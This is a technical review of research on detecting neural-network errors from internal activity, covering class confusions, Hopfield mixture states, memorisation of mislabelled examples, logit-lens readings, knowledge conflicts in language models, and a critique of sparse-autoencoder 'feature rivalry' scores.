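Image classifiers tend to confuse some pairs of classes more than others. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests ways to detect a ten-class image classifier's errors, the two most common mistakes were labelling dogs as cats (67 times) and cats as dogs (66 times). Some researchers have tried to predict such pairs from the network's internal patterns.

Dai, Tan and Zhan (2017), in *Understanding the Feedforward Artificial Neural Network Model*, used a network's weights to calculate the hidden pattern that should activate each output unit most strongly, which they called a *class pathway*. They meant the distance between two pathways to show how easily the network would confuse the two classes. They tested this on 70,000 digits with added noise, of which the network mislabelled 1,954. About 81% of the wrong answers were among the four classes whose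 pathways were closest to that of the true class, compared with the 44% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. About 81% of the wrong answers were also 3, 8 or 9, the three digits whose pathways were closest to the others on average. These digits are probably among the four nearest classes for most digits, so the result may largely reflect a bias towards those answers. The noisy test set also included images from the training set.

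*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) used activations instead of weights. For each class that a network predicts, its tool, DeepInspect, calculates the share of images that activate each unit above 0.5. It flags two classes if their shares are unusually similar across units, without needing true labels. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, an average of 72.6% of the confusions it reported were genuine.

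Both methods detect which known classes are likely to compete, but they describe whole classes, not single images. Every 4 would get the same warning about 9s, whether its top was open or nearly closed. The methods could still help a detector for single images by showing which competing classes it should check most closely.

### Why softmax confidence is hard to beat

Recent comparisons have mostly favoured softmax confidence for finding ordinary errors. In *ShiftGuard*, a score based on the distance between hidden features contained some information about errors but ranked them less well than confidence did. Confidence did better even though the classifier was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4% on the images used to fit the detector. Adding the distance score to confidence and entropy made detection worse, though this result comes from a single run.

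*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested an alternative that doesn't use hidden layers, which is to change an image slightly and check whether the classifier's answer stays the same. Softmax confidence found errors better than this check on all four datasets and in all 16 configurations of the main comparison. The gap between the top two output probabilities was also among the best scores. Nozari's preferred measure of conflict therefore works well at the output, but there it is closely related to confidence. Entropy is too, and in *ShiftGuard* it ranked the test images in almost exactly the same order as confidence.

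A likely explanation is that the later layers already learn during training to weigh the competing evidence. If activity in the 9 pattern affects the answer for a 4, it will usually also lower the softmax probability of 4. If the activity has little effect on the answer, as with the distractors that some of Jaffe and colleagues' networks kept separate from the target, it raises a conflict score computed from the hidden layers without making a mistake much more likely.

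A hidden-layer detector can add information only if the network loses useful evidence before the output. Researchers could test for this directly by measuring the activity of the rival candidates in a hidden layer and comparing right and wrong answers that have the same softmax confidence. The closest result so far comes from Font and colleagues, who got a small improvement on photographs by adding their measures to softmax. Their network mislabelled about four photographs in ten.

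## Memorised examples and mixed memories

Researchers usually test error detectors on images that are new to the network. On its training images, a network can also be right only because it has seen them before. Suppose someone has labelled a clear 4 as a 9, and a network has learned to give that answer. Everything else it has learned about digits favours 4. The image might therefore produce conflict, with evidence for 4 active alongside the stored answer 9, or it might produce none, because the network has a code used only for this image that leads straight to 9. Finding a unique on/off code for the image wouldn't show which of these happened, since even untrained networks give almost every digit image its own code.

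### Recall in a Hopfield network

It is easiest to follow a single memory in the recurrent network that Hopfield described in 1982, the source of the energy formula for conflict. Each of its N units has the value +1 or −1. To store a set of patterns, we set the weight between units i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ · ξⱼ

where ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a stored pattern and the sum runs over all the stored patterns. Two units that usually have the same value get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Spiking representation learning for associative memories*, describe this kind of learning as Hebbian, meaning that connections between units grow stronger when the units are active together.

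Recall starts from a cue, such as a damaged copy of a stored pattern. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total as its new value. These updates repeat until no unit changes.

The *overlap* between the network's current state and a stored pattern is the share of units that agree minus the share that disagree. It is 1 for identical patterns, about 0 for unrelated ones and 0.5 if three units in four agree. With the weights above, the total input to unit i is

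input = Σ m · ξᵢ

where m is the overlap with each stored pattern. Every memory therefore votes for its own values, and its vote counts in proportion to how closely the current state resembles it.

When the network's state exactly matches a stored pattern, that pattern pushes each unit toward its correct value with strength 1. The other patterns have small random overlaps with the state, which together add noise called *crosstalk*. For P random patterns in a network of N units, its typical size is about √(P/N). With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, that is 0.22, which is almost never enough to flip a unit. With 138 patterns it is 0.37, and about three or four units flip at the first update. These errors weaken the push toward the correct pattern and can cause more errors. In the 1980s, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated that large networks can hold about 0.138 random patterns per unit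 before recall breaks down.

Real images are harder to store. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that similar patterns interfere with each other and create spurious memories, which are stable states that don't match any stored pattern.

### Why a blend of three memories can be stable

One kind of spurious memory is a *mixture state*. To make one from three stored patterns, we give each unit the value it has in at least two of them. The example below uses eight units, one for each combination of values a unit can have across the three patterns.

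| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Blend | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |

The blend agrees with each pattern on six of the eight units, so its overlap with each is 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5. In a large network with random patterns, the eight combinations are about equally common, so the overlaps are again close to 0.5.

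The blend is stable if each unit's input, 0.5 × (A + B + C), has the same sign as the unit's current value. Unit 1 is positive in all three patterns, so its input is 1.5. Unit 2 is positive in two of them, so its input is 0.5. The signs match for every unit, so no unit changes. The network has settled into a recall error, with three memories half active at once.

The blend is less robust than a true memory, because three-quarters of its units have an input of only 0.5 supporting their current state, while every unit in a recalled pattern has 1. Its energy is also higher, at −0.375N compared with −0.5N (counting each pair of units once). In this network, high energy could therefore be a sign of a blend even if we didn't know the stored patterns.

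A cue can lead to the blend even when it overlaps more with one memory than with either of the others. If we ignore crosstalk and update all the units together, the network recalls a memory only if that memory's overlap with the cue is greater than the other two overlaps combined. Overlaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 lead to the first memory, but 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 lead to the blend.

Competition between two memories, such as one stored 4 and one stored 9, doesn't produce a stable blend of this kind. If the network's state overlaps one memory by 0.5 and the other by 0.4, the first determines the sign of every input, and the network recalls that memory. If the overlaps are equal, the two memories' contributions cancel on the half of the units where they disagree, and crosstalk from other stored memories determines the sign there.

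When a Hopfield network recalls a pattern correctly, the other stored patterns contribute only crosstalk to the final state. This supports the expectation that a memory determines the answer by itself. But a Hopfield network learns no general rule about digits that a stored pattern could contradict, so we can't use it to learn what happens to our mislabelled 4.

### Between copying and generalising

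Newer associative memories can blend two stored patterns. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which each memory makes a dip in the energy, and a number β controls how narrow the dips are. Two memories a distance d apart have separate dips when βd² is greater than 2. At 2 or below, the dips merge into one, with its lowest point halfway between the memories, so every cue leads to the same blend.

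Pham and colleagues used this theory to study *diffusion models*, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They treated generation as an attempt to recall a training image. For each of four image collections, they trained 38 models on training sets ranging from two images to the whole collection. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on.

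The researchers sorted the generated images by looking for near-duplicates. A memorised image nearly matches a training image. A spurious image has no match in the training set but appears repeatedly among the generated images, which suggests that the model has a stable state at that image. A generalised image has no match among the training images or the other generated images. With small training sets, the models produced mostly memorised images. As the sets grew, memorised images became rarer and generalised images more common, while spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes.

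One spurious image from a model trained on pictures of clothing is a shirt with one sleeve. The training set contained many shirts with two sleeves or none, but not this one. Pham and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim spurious states are mixtures, although this image may look like a blend of stored shirts. The spurious images also differ from the Hopfield blend in two ways. The blend can exist with only three stored patterns, far below capacity, while the spurious images appeared as the models stopped being able to store everything. And in the models trained on CIFAR-10, spurious images had lower average energy than memorised ones during the transition, so high energy would not have identified them.

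*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes generalisation in diffusion models as a failure to store all the training data as memories. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cautions that it remains unproven whether spurious states cause this generalisation. The results on memorised images again suggest recall without competition. Each copied image had a large region of starting points that led back to it, and there was no sign that a competing image remained active at the end.

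### Measuring how far a classifier has memorised an example

In a classifier, we first need to know which examples it has memorised. Feldman's *memorisation score* compares networks trained with and without an example:

score = P(given label | trained with it) − P(given label | trained without it)

Suppose every network trained with our mislabelled 4 classifies it as a 9, but only 1% of those trained without it do. The mislabelled 4 then has a score of 0.99. An ordinary 4 scores close to 0, because networks recognise it whether or not they were trained on it. An oddly written 4 with the correct label might score 0.7, so a high score doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

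Estimating the score takes a lot of computation. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) describes how Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100. Each image was therefore in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200.

A high score means that training on the other examples alone would not reliably produce the given label. It doesn't show whether the answer favoured by those other examples is still active inside a network trained on this one.

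### Where a classifier stores its exceptions

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur classified each image by its nearest neighbours in every layer of a network. They defined an image's *prediction depth* as the first layer from which onward this classification always matched the network's final one. Networks tended to learn images with a large prediction depth later, and to be less accurate and less confident on them.

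For our mislabelled 4, a large prediction depth would mean that the early layers group it with the 4s and the network switches to 9 only near the output. This would give the first expectation only limited support, because the two answers would appear in different layers and not necessarily together in one. It would also fit the idea that early layers generalise and later layers memorise.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) challenged the idea that memorisation is confined to the last few layers. It found that memorisation often depends on a small set of units, but that these can be spread across layers. It also introduced *example-tied dropout*, a training method that forces memorisation into chosen units. Most units stay active throughout training, but each example also has a few that are active only when the network trains on it.

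Switching off the example-specific units after training reduced accuracy on mislabelled examples, measured against their wrong labels, from 100% to 0.1% on MNIST and from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10. Most correctly labelled training images were unaffected, and the ones the network got wrong were unusual or ambiguous.

These accuracies don't show which answers replaced the wrong labels. But a network that guessed randomly among ten digits would give the wrong label about 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.1% suggests that the remaining units gave a different, definite answer, presumably the true digit in most cases.

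If so, each expectation is partly right. The private units determined the answer, but the shared units still held the general rule, which determined the answer once the private units were removed. The test does not show whether the shared units' evidence for the true digit was active at the same time as the private units, because it changed the network's activity instead of measuring both candidates in it. Because the training method created the separation, ordinary networks may mix memorised examples and the general rule much more.

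### A feature that appeared only once

A network can also memorise part of an image. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, added a 5-by-5-pixel letter to a corner of one training image. After training, they put the same letter on other training images with the same label and compared the results with those for random patches.

They repeated this for 100 randomly chosen images in each collection. In the five strongest cases for digits, the letter raised the average probability of the label by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the effect was similar in the five strongest for photographs. For some images the letter lowered the probability, so a network doesn't always memorise such a feature, and the top five overstate the typical effect.

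Hartley and Tsaftaris also tested whether common ways to prevent overfitting, such as dropout and altered copies of the training images, would stop this. The methods did not, and on some collections the networks became more sensitive to the letter. This second test measured how much the letter changed the network's probabilities on unrelated images, not which label it favoured.

A memorised letter on a 4 need not cause any conflict during training, because the letter and the digit support the same label. Conflict would arise if the letter later appeared on a 9, where it would be evidence for 4 in an image that otherwise looks like a 9. Hartley and Tsaftaris describe a similar risk in medicine, where one training X-ray still shows a patient's name and the classifier misdiagnoses another patient with the same name. Their experiments support the idea that a stored feature affects the output,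 but they didn't measure conflict on images where the feature points to the wrong class.

### Traces of memorisation in the output scores

Torkamani and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in the scores just before the softmax. For each training image, they calculated how well the other images of its class cover its position in the space of scores, and divided this by the coverage from training images of all classes. An image with a low ratio is close to images from other classes. Coverage is a weighted sum of similarities that shrink with distance, and the weights are smaller in crowded regions so that a dense cluster doesn't outweigh a few isolated images.

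They tested the ratio on a network that labelled every CIFAR-100 training image correctly. The table gives its rank correlation with Feldman's score and the number of the 500 most memorised images that each measure placed in its own top 500. Choosing 500 images at random would find about five of them.

| Measure | Correlation with memorisation | Found among the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio, best setting | −0.763 | 88 |
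| Entropy | 0.661 | 19 |
| Gap between the top two scores | −0.655 | 18 |
| Softmax confidence | −0.507 | 19 |

The network always gave the stored label, but for memorised images its score for that label tended to be less decisive and closer to the scores for other classes. This supports the first expectation at the last layer, but it is a correlation in a single network, and many memorised images are simply unusual. Torkamani and colleagues also chose the ratio's distance setting mainly by trial and error, and even the best setting missed more than 80% of the most memorised images.

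Images with deliberately wrong labels give a cleaner test because the researcher knows both the true label and the wrong one the network stored. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) gave a fixed share of MNIST training digits random wrong labels and trained a network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs (passes through the data).

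The network learned the true digits first. With 20% of labels wrong, it gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images after five epochs. It began to memorise the wrong labels around epoch 11, and had memorised half of them by epoch 18 and 98% by the end. Memorising them made the network less accurate on new images, with accuracy falling from a peak of 97.3% to 85.5%. With 80% of labels wrong, it fell from 86.3% to 20.0%.

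Baygorrea and Gomes then tested whether they could identify the mislabelled images from the output probabilities, without using the labels. The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged or counted over the first 50 epochs.

| Score | 20% wrong labels | 80% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in probabilities between epochs | 0.969 | 0.589 |
| Changes of answer between epochs | 0.928 | 0.659 |
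| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.913 | 0.588 |
| Entropy | 0.831 | 0.571 |
| Statistical complexity | 0.707 | 0.401 |

At the lower noise rate, the gap between the top two outputs works well, but mostly because of the period when the wrong label is replacing the true one. Over the first ten epochs, before much memorisation, its AUROC is only 0.687. The two most successful scores detect this replacement directly by tracking how the probabilities or answers change. In these networks, the output shows the two labels competing during training, which is different from conflict in the finished network.

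*Statistical complexity*, the measure the study set out to examine, did poorly. It multiplies entropy by the distribution's distance from an even spread, so it is zero both when one digit has all the probability and when all ten share it equally. Its maximum, about 0.25, occurs when one digit has a probability of 0.76 and the other nine share the rest equally. An even split between 4 and 9 gives only 0.13, so it is a poor measure of competition between two digits.

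Baygorrea and Gomes fixed ten hypotheses in advance. Five passed, four failed, and one couldn't be tested because no network trained with wrong labels fitted all of those labels. One failed hypothesis was that complexity would detect mislabelled images about as well as established scores. Those scores had an advantage because they use the given label, which complexity doesn't. But the simpler scores in the table don't use it either, and they also did better than complexity.

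In later runs with a different training method, the networks did fit every label. With 20% wrong labels, complexity was between 0.008 and 0.009 for mislabelled images and 0.0026 for correctly labelled ones. The difference might be a faint trace of the overridden answer, but both values are far below the maximum of 0.25. With 80% wrong labels, the value for correctly labelled images rose to 0.0073, and the difference almost vanished.

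All these measurements come from the output. For hidden layers, Baygorrea and Gomes cite Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), who found that networks trained on shuffled labels can keep information in those layers that helps to recover the true labels. This favours the first expectation if the networks use that information when choosing an answer.

### The right sum behind a memorised wrong one

Small language models make it easier to examine what happens between layers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. For 5% of the additions, they replaced the correct sum with one that was wrong in every digit, which the model could learn only by memorising it.

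The model learned to add before it memorised the false sums. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct first digit for almost all the falsified additions, although it had never seen their correct sums. After step 5,000, it began to give the false digits instead. It could still add, however. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of a memorised addition, the model completed the sum with almost perfect accuracy.

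They then used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which answer that layer ranks highest. At layer 2, the top answer was the correct first digit for about 50% of the falsified additions and the memorised digit for about 10%, roughly the rate expected from guessing. At layer 3, the last layer, it was the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%.

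The correct answer was therefore present inside the model, as the first expectation requires, but the memorised answer mostly appeared after it rather than alongside it. The lens shows only the top-ranked answer, so a weaker competing answer could have been active in either layer. A conflict score at the last layer might still detect almost no conflict.

A second model, with eight layers, provides better evidence that both answers can be present in the same part of a network. It learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Again, some training answers were false. Simple probes identified the correct person at layer 5 for more than 30% of the falsified questions, compared with 5% by guessing. The probes also became better at identifying the memorised person from layer 4 onwards. These are averages over many questions, so they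 don't prove that both people were detectable for the same question.

To answer correctly, the model first has to work out who Adam's mentor is. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the hidden patterns, the memorised answers became much less likely, especially when they removed it at layer 2. The effect on correct answers to new questions was larger. Memorisation in this model therefore used some of the same intermediate results as the general method, rather than competing with it or bypassing it with a separate code for the whole question.

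The addition model shows how this can work in a single unit. The correct sum of 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the model had memorised 6108. One influential unit normally responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for this addition fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, which removed support for the correct first digit.

Du and colleagues tested the role of such changes by restoring the earlier activations in whole layers. Doing this in the higher layers sharply weakened the memorised answers but barely affected new additions. The model had memorised the false sum partly by reducing the evidence for the true one, so a strong memory could leave very little conflict near the output. Du and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, and their model had to memorise only a small share of false answers.

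## Competing features and competing answers inside language models

Du and colleagues knew which competing answers to look for in their small models because they had chosen both the true and the false sums. In an ordinary language model, researchers have to find the competing answers first. Some look for two specific answers, such as a fact the model has learned and a false statement in the prompt. Others look for general signs of competition among features without knowing which answers the features support.

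### Reading answers between the layers

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer reads these numbers and adds its result to them. One part of each layer, called *attention*, copies information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a direction for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives a token a higher score going into the softmax.

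The logit lens allows the same comparison after an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and halfway through the model the lens gives scores of 6.0 for Paris, 5.5 for Rome and far less for everything else. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 0.62 for Paris and 0.38 for Rome. If the scores after the last layer are 9 and 4, Paris has a probability of 0.99, and the output no longer shows that Rome was close behind Paris halfway through.

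In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out that the lens treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing. They describe two alternatives. The *tuned lens* learns a correction for each layer. The *J-lens* estimates how a small change in one layer affects the last layer on average, and uses that estimate to translate the earlier pattern.

With any of these lenses, a list of the top few tokens can miss a weak candidate. Braun and colleagues checked whether words such as "unclear" or "doubtful" were among the top 15 tokens when three models had finished reasoning about a question. These words appeared in at most 0.1% of cases, although the same patterns contained enough information about doubt to help predict wrong answers. Researchers who want to measure conflict between the answers "Paris" and "Rome" should therefore record both scores at every layer, not only the top answer.

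### A stored fact against a contradicting prompt

Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The model can recall Paris or copy Rome. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of competition in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They used the scores to trace the two mechanisms through the model's components, then changed the attention to particular positions in the text. These changes gave causal evidence that some of the positions control how strong a mechanism is.

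It is less clear how far the result extends to other models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. Attention contributed most to the competition, and some of its components, called heads, specialised in one kind of information. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised, so it would be harder to find a few that determine the outcome.

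Other researchers tried to detect when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) trained simple probes to distinguish these prompts from ones that agree with what the model has learned. The probes read the activation pattern at the last token before the answer and worked best in the middle layers. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found no sign of the contradiction in the early layers. In Llama3-8B, it found that the shape of the activation pattern, such as how much of the activity a few units carried, indicated whether the model would answer from the prompt or from its memory.

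These probe results are correlations, and a probe for contradiction doesn't measure whether two answers are active at once. A model could detect that Rome contradicts its memory, drop Paris immediately and still carry a signal of the inconsistency. The contradiction is also a poor guide to error, because Rome is the right answer if a user asks what the text says.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* extended this work to long chains of reasoning about pictures and text. Each test case contained one contradiction between two of three sources: the picture, the text and what the model had learned. Three models produced more than 7,500 chains, and a language model marked the passages that relied on incompatible information. Between 78% and 90% of the chains had at least one such passage, but these passages made up only about 4% to 7% of the tokens.

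Simple probes detected the marked passages and their type of contradiction with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99 when each passage was assigned the highest probe score within it. Single tokens were harder to classify, and in one test the probe missed 47% of the conflicting tokens and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. The signal was strongest between layers 15 and 22 in the two smaller models and around layer 39 in the larger one.

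The labels came from the models' own text, so the probes may partly detect that a model is writing about a contradiction, which is different from finding the patterns for two incompatible answers in the same layer.

The researchers also tried to change the outcome. In one method, they used the probe to rate the likely next tokens and favoured those that seemed least likely to lead to conflict. A separate language model then checked the claims against the picture, the text or general knowledge. Obvious errors fell by about 30% when the researchers guided the model towards the reliable source. Guiding it towards the unreliable source usually had little effect or made the output worse.

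This intervention shows that the probe can help a model avoid errors. But it acts on the choice of tokens, so it can't show that competing activity in a hidden layer caused the errors. A second method shifted the hidden pattern directly and also reduced errors, although it rarely produced a lasting increase in claims that the reliable source supported. This is better evidence that hidden activity affects errors, but the shift could have strengthened one source's influence without removing a conflict.

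### Feature Rivalry

*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) looked for competition without choosing the rival answers in advance. It used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite an activation pattern as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Each feature has a direction, called its *decoder vector*, which it adds to the reconstructed pattern in proportion to its activation. Each layer's list had 16,384 features, of which roughly 71 were active at a time. The autoencoders came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

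Harshavardhan took 2,000 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, and had Gemma-2-2B answer each one 20 times with random variation. He calculated the normalised entropy of the answers' first words, which is 1 only if all 20 differ. He called questions with entropy above 0.7 ambiguous, and compared 200 of them with 200 questions below 0.5.

This split doesn't isolate questions where two answers compete. If a model answers Paris ten times and Rome ten times, the normalised entropy is only 0.23, which puts the question in the "unambiguous" group. An even split among four answers still gives only 0.46. The entropy exceeds 0.7 only if the answers begin with at least nine different words. Harshavardhan describes the high-entropy questions as mostly about obscure subjects, such as the directors of rare films, so the group probably reflects missing knowledge more than conflict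 between answers. Different wordings of one answer, or several correct answers, can also raise the entropy.

To measure rivalry, Harshavardhan recorded the features at the last token of each question in 13 layers. He kept up to 300 features per layer and calculated the correlation between each pair's activations across the 200 questions in a group. The rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry. The score was more negative for high-entropy questions in most layers, and the differences in layers 0 and 12 were statistically significant (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ and 5.8 × 10⁻⁵).

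### What a negative correlation shows

Harshavardhan proposes that when the model is uncertain, several concepts become active and suppress one another. A negative correlation between two features across questions is weak evidence for this, because it can arise even if the features are never active together.

Suppose we show a classifier five clear 4s and five clear 9s. The 4 feature has an activation of 1 for every 4 and 0 for every 9, and the 9 feature does the reverse. The correlation between the two features is −1, the strongest possible rivalry score, even though the features don't conflict in any image. If we replace one clear 4 and one clear 9 with ambiguous digits that fully activate both features, the features conflict in two images, but the correlation weakens to −0.67.

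Two features can also have a correlation of −1 when both are active for every image. This happens if their activations are 0.6 and 0.4 for half of the images and 0.4 and 0.6 for the rest. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether features compete within an input or respond to different inputs. A direct test would multiply the activations of two features for each question, as the energy formula does, and compare the products.

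The score also depends on how often features are active. If two on/off features are each active for 10% of questions, but never for the same question, their correlation is −0.11. If each is active for 30%, it is −0.43. Features can therefore seem to compete more strongly on one group of questions only because they are active more often there.

The p-values also exaggerate the evidence. The test treats the correlations of all 44,850 feature pairs as independent samples, but each of the 300 features belongs to 299 pairs. All the correlations also come from the same 200 questions, so one unusual question can shift thousands of them. Harshavardhan could have avoided this by repeatedly shuffling the 400 questions between the groups and counting how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones.

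The differences are small. If the test used all 44,850 pairs in each group, the p-values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.52 for layer 0 and 0.51 for layer 12, barely better than guessing. The test compares the whole range of correlations, so it doesn't directly test the 5th percentile that defines rivalry.

### The claim about layer 0

Harshavardhan concludes from the layer 0 result that the model encodes uncertainty before any attention or other processing. The documentation for the autoencoders contradicts this. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the description of the set for this model, lists autoencoders for token embeddings, the model's initial numbers for each token, separately from autoencoders for the residual stream. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k*, a reference page for a larger model in the family, places the layer 0 reading point in the residual stream after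 the first block. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* uses the same convention for layer 12 of the smaller model.

The features in layer 0 therefore come from a pattern that has already passed through one round of attention and processing. This also fits the result better, because if every question ends with the same token, such as a question mark, the initial numbers at that position are identical for every question and can't correlate with anything.

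After the first block, the last token can carry information about the other words in the question, and those words differ considerably between the two groups. Harshavardhan says low-entropy questions typically ask for the capitals of major countries or who wrote famous works, while high-entropy ones typically ask for film directors and composers of little-known works. Drawing both groups from one collection is better than comparing two collections because it keeps the general format similar, but the subjects still differ. The difference in layer 0 may only reflect what the questions are about.

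Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the autoencoders on models without instruction training, and released versions for an instruction-trained model only at the 9-billion-parameter size. Harshavardhan used the instruction-trained 2-billion-parameter model, so the features may describe its activity less accurately. His formula for feature activations also keeps all positive values, but the published autoencoders use a function, JumpReLU, that sets weak ones to zero. If his code follows the formula, it may count features that should be off.

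### Steering between two features

Harshavardhan also tested whether rival features influence the model's answers. For each of 20 strongly rival pairs, he subtracted the second feature's decoder vector from the first's to get a direction that favours the first feature. He scaled this direction to a fixed length and added it to the last token in layer 10. For comparison, he added a random direction in the same way.

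The rival direction changed an average of 20% of the answers on 50 high-entropy questions per pair, compared with 14% for the random direction. It changed more answers than the random direction for 15 of the 20 pairs. That fell to 14 pairs at twice the strength, and the advantage weakened further at four times the strength.

This result is causal, but it doesn't show that competition between the features caused the effect. A direction built from learned features might affect the output more than a random one even if the features were unrelated. A fairer control would use differences between features that aren't negatively correlated. Harshavardhan found no clear relationship between how strongly a pair was correlated and how much it affected the answers, which is another reason to doubt that competition explains the effect.

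Harshavardhan counted any change in the answer, without checking whether the model switched between two competing answers or whether a right answer became wrong. Layer 10 is also an odd choice. He selected it because it had the largest gap in rivalry scores, but that gap wasn't significant in his own test.

### Predicting wrong answers from rivalry

A correlation can only be calculated across many questions, so Harshavardhan used a different score for single answers. For each question, he took the 50 most active features in layer 10, calculated the cosine between every pair of their decoder vectors, and used the 5th percentile as the score. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A lower score therefore means that more of the active features point away from each other.

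The decoder vectors are fixed once the autoencoder is trained. The score uses activations only to choose the 50 features, then ignores how strongly each is active. It also isn't necessarily low for rival answers. Paris and Rome are both European capitals, so their features could point in similar directions and still support incompatible answers. Harshavardhan acknowledges that this score is only a proxy for the first one. Even if it predicts mistakes, negative correlations may not.

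On the 400 questions, the score distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the top token, a form of softmax confidence.

Both values may be higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the test combined the low- and high-entropy groups and left out the questions between them. If, hypothetically, the model answered 80% of the low-entropy questions and 10% of the high-entropy ones correctly, a score that identified only a question's group would reach an AUROC of 0.85, even though it couldn't find the mistakes within either group. The rivalry score might similarly detect whether a question is about a famous subject. Calculating the AUROC within each group, or on a random sample of PopQA, would test this.

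Harshavardhan also didn't test whether rivalry adds anything to softmax confidence, for example by combining the two scores. The result therefore supports only the claim that one property of the active features is associated with correctness in one small model.

### Agreement between separate answers

Another approach compares the activity behind different answers to the same question. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer each question 64 times. For each answer, they recorded which neurons contributed most to its tokens. They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of neurons they shared by the number that appeared in either. If two answers each used 1,000 neurons and shared 600, the overlap is 600/1,400, or about 0.43.

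In the first experiment, correct answers to competition mathematics problems tended to have similar sets of active neurons, while the sets for wrong answers varied more. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the answer whose set had the highest total overlap with those of its closest neighbours. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on mathematics problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Average of 64 answers | Highest neuron overlap | Majority vote |
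|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think | 74.6 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.7 | 55.0 | 66.7 |

The method did about as well as a majority vote for two of the models but much worse for the third. Its advantage is that it can choose between answers that people can't easily compare as text, such as computer programs, but on programming tasks its choices were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the average answer.

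Chen and colleagues also found that correct mathematics answers used fewer different neurons than wrong answers, even at the same length. Their method selects about 500 neurons for every token and then combines them across the answer, so the total depends mainly on how much the selection changes from token to token. A model that switches repeatedly between approaches could therefore use many neurons over time without ever having two candidates active at once. On programming tasks the pattern was weaker, and in some cases choosing the answer with the most neurons worked better.

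These results are correlations, because the researchers used the neurons to choose between finished or partly written answers but didn't change any activity inside the models. The 64 answers may also disagree without conflict within any of them, because each could follow one approach from start to finish.

### Conflicting evidence, ambiguity and missing information

Harshavardhan could not tell from high entropy whether the model had two strong candidates or no good one. Braun and colleagues tried to separate the reasons for uncertainty in three larger reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They chose four categories: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

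Braun and colleagues began with published lists of words that express doubt or certainty in four categories. For conflicting evidence, the doubtful words included "contradictory" and "inconsistent", and the certain ones included "conclusive" and "unambiguously". They used the J-lens to translate each word into a direction in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. For each category, they subtracted the average direction for the certain words from the average for the doubtful ones, then made the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another. The part of a hidden pattern that lies along each direction gives a reading for that category.

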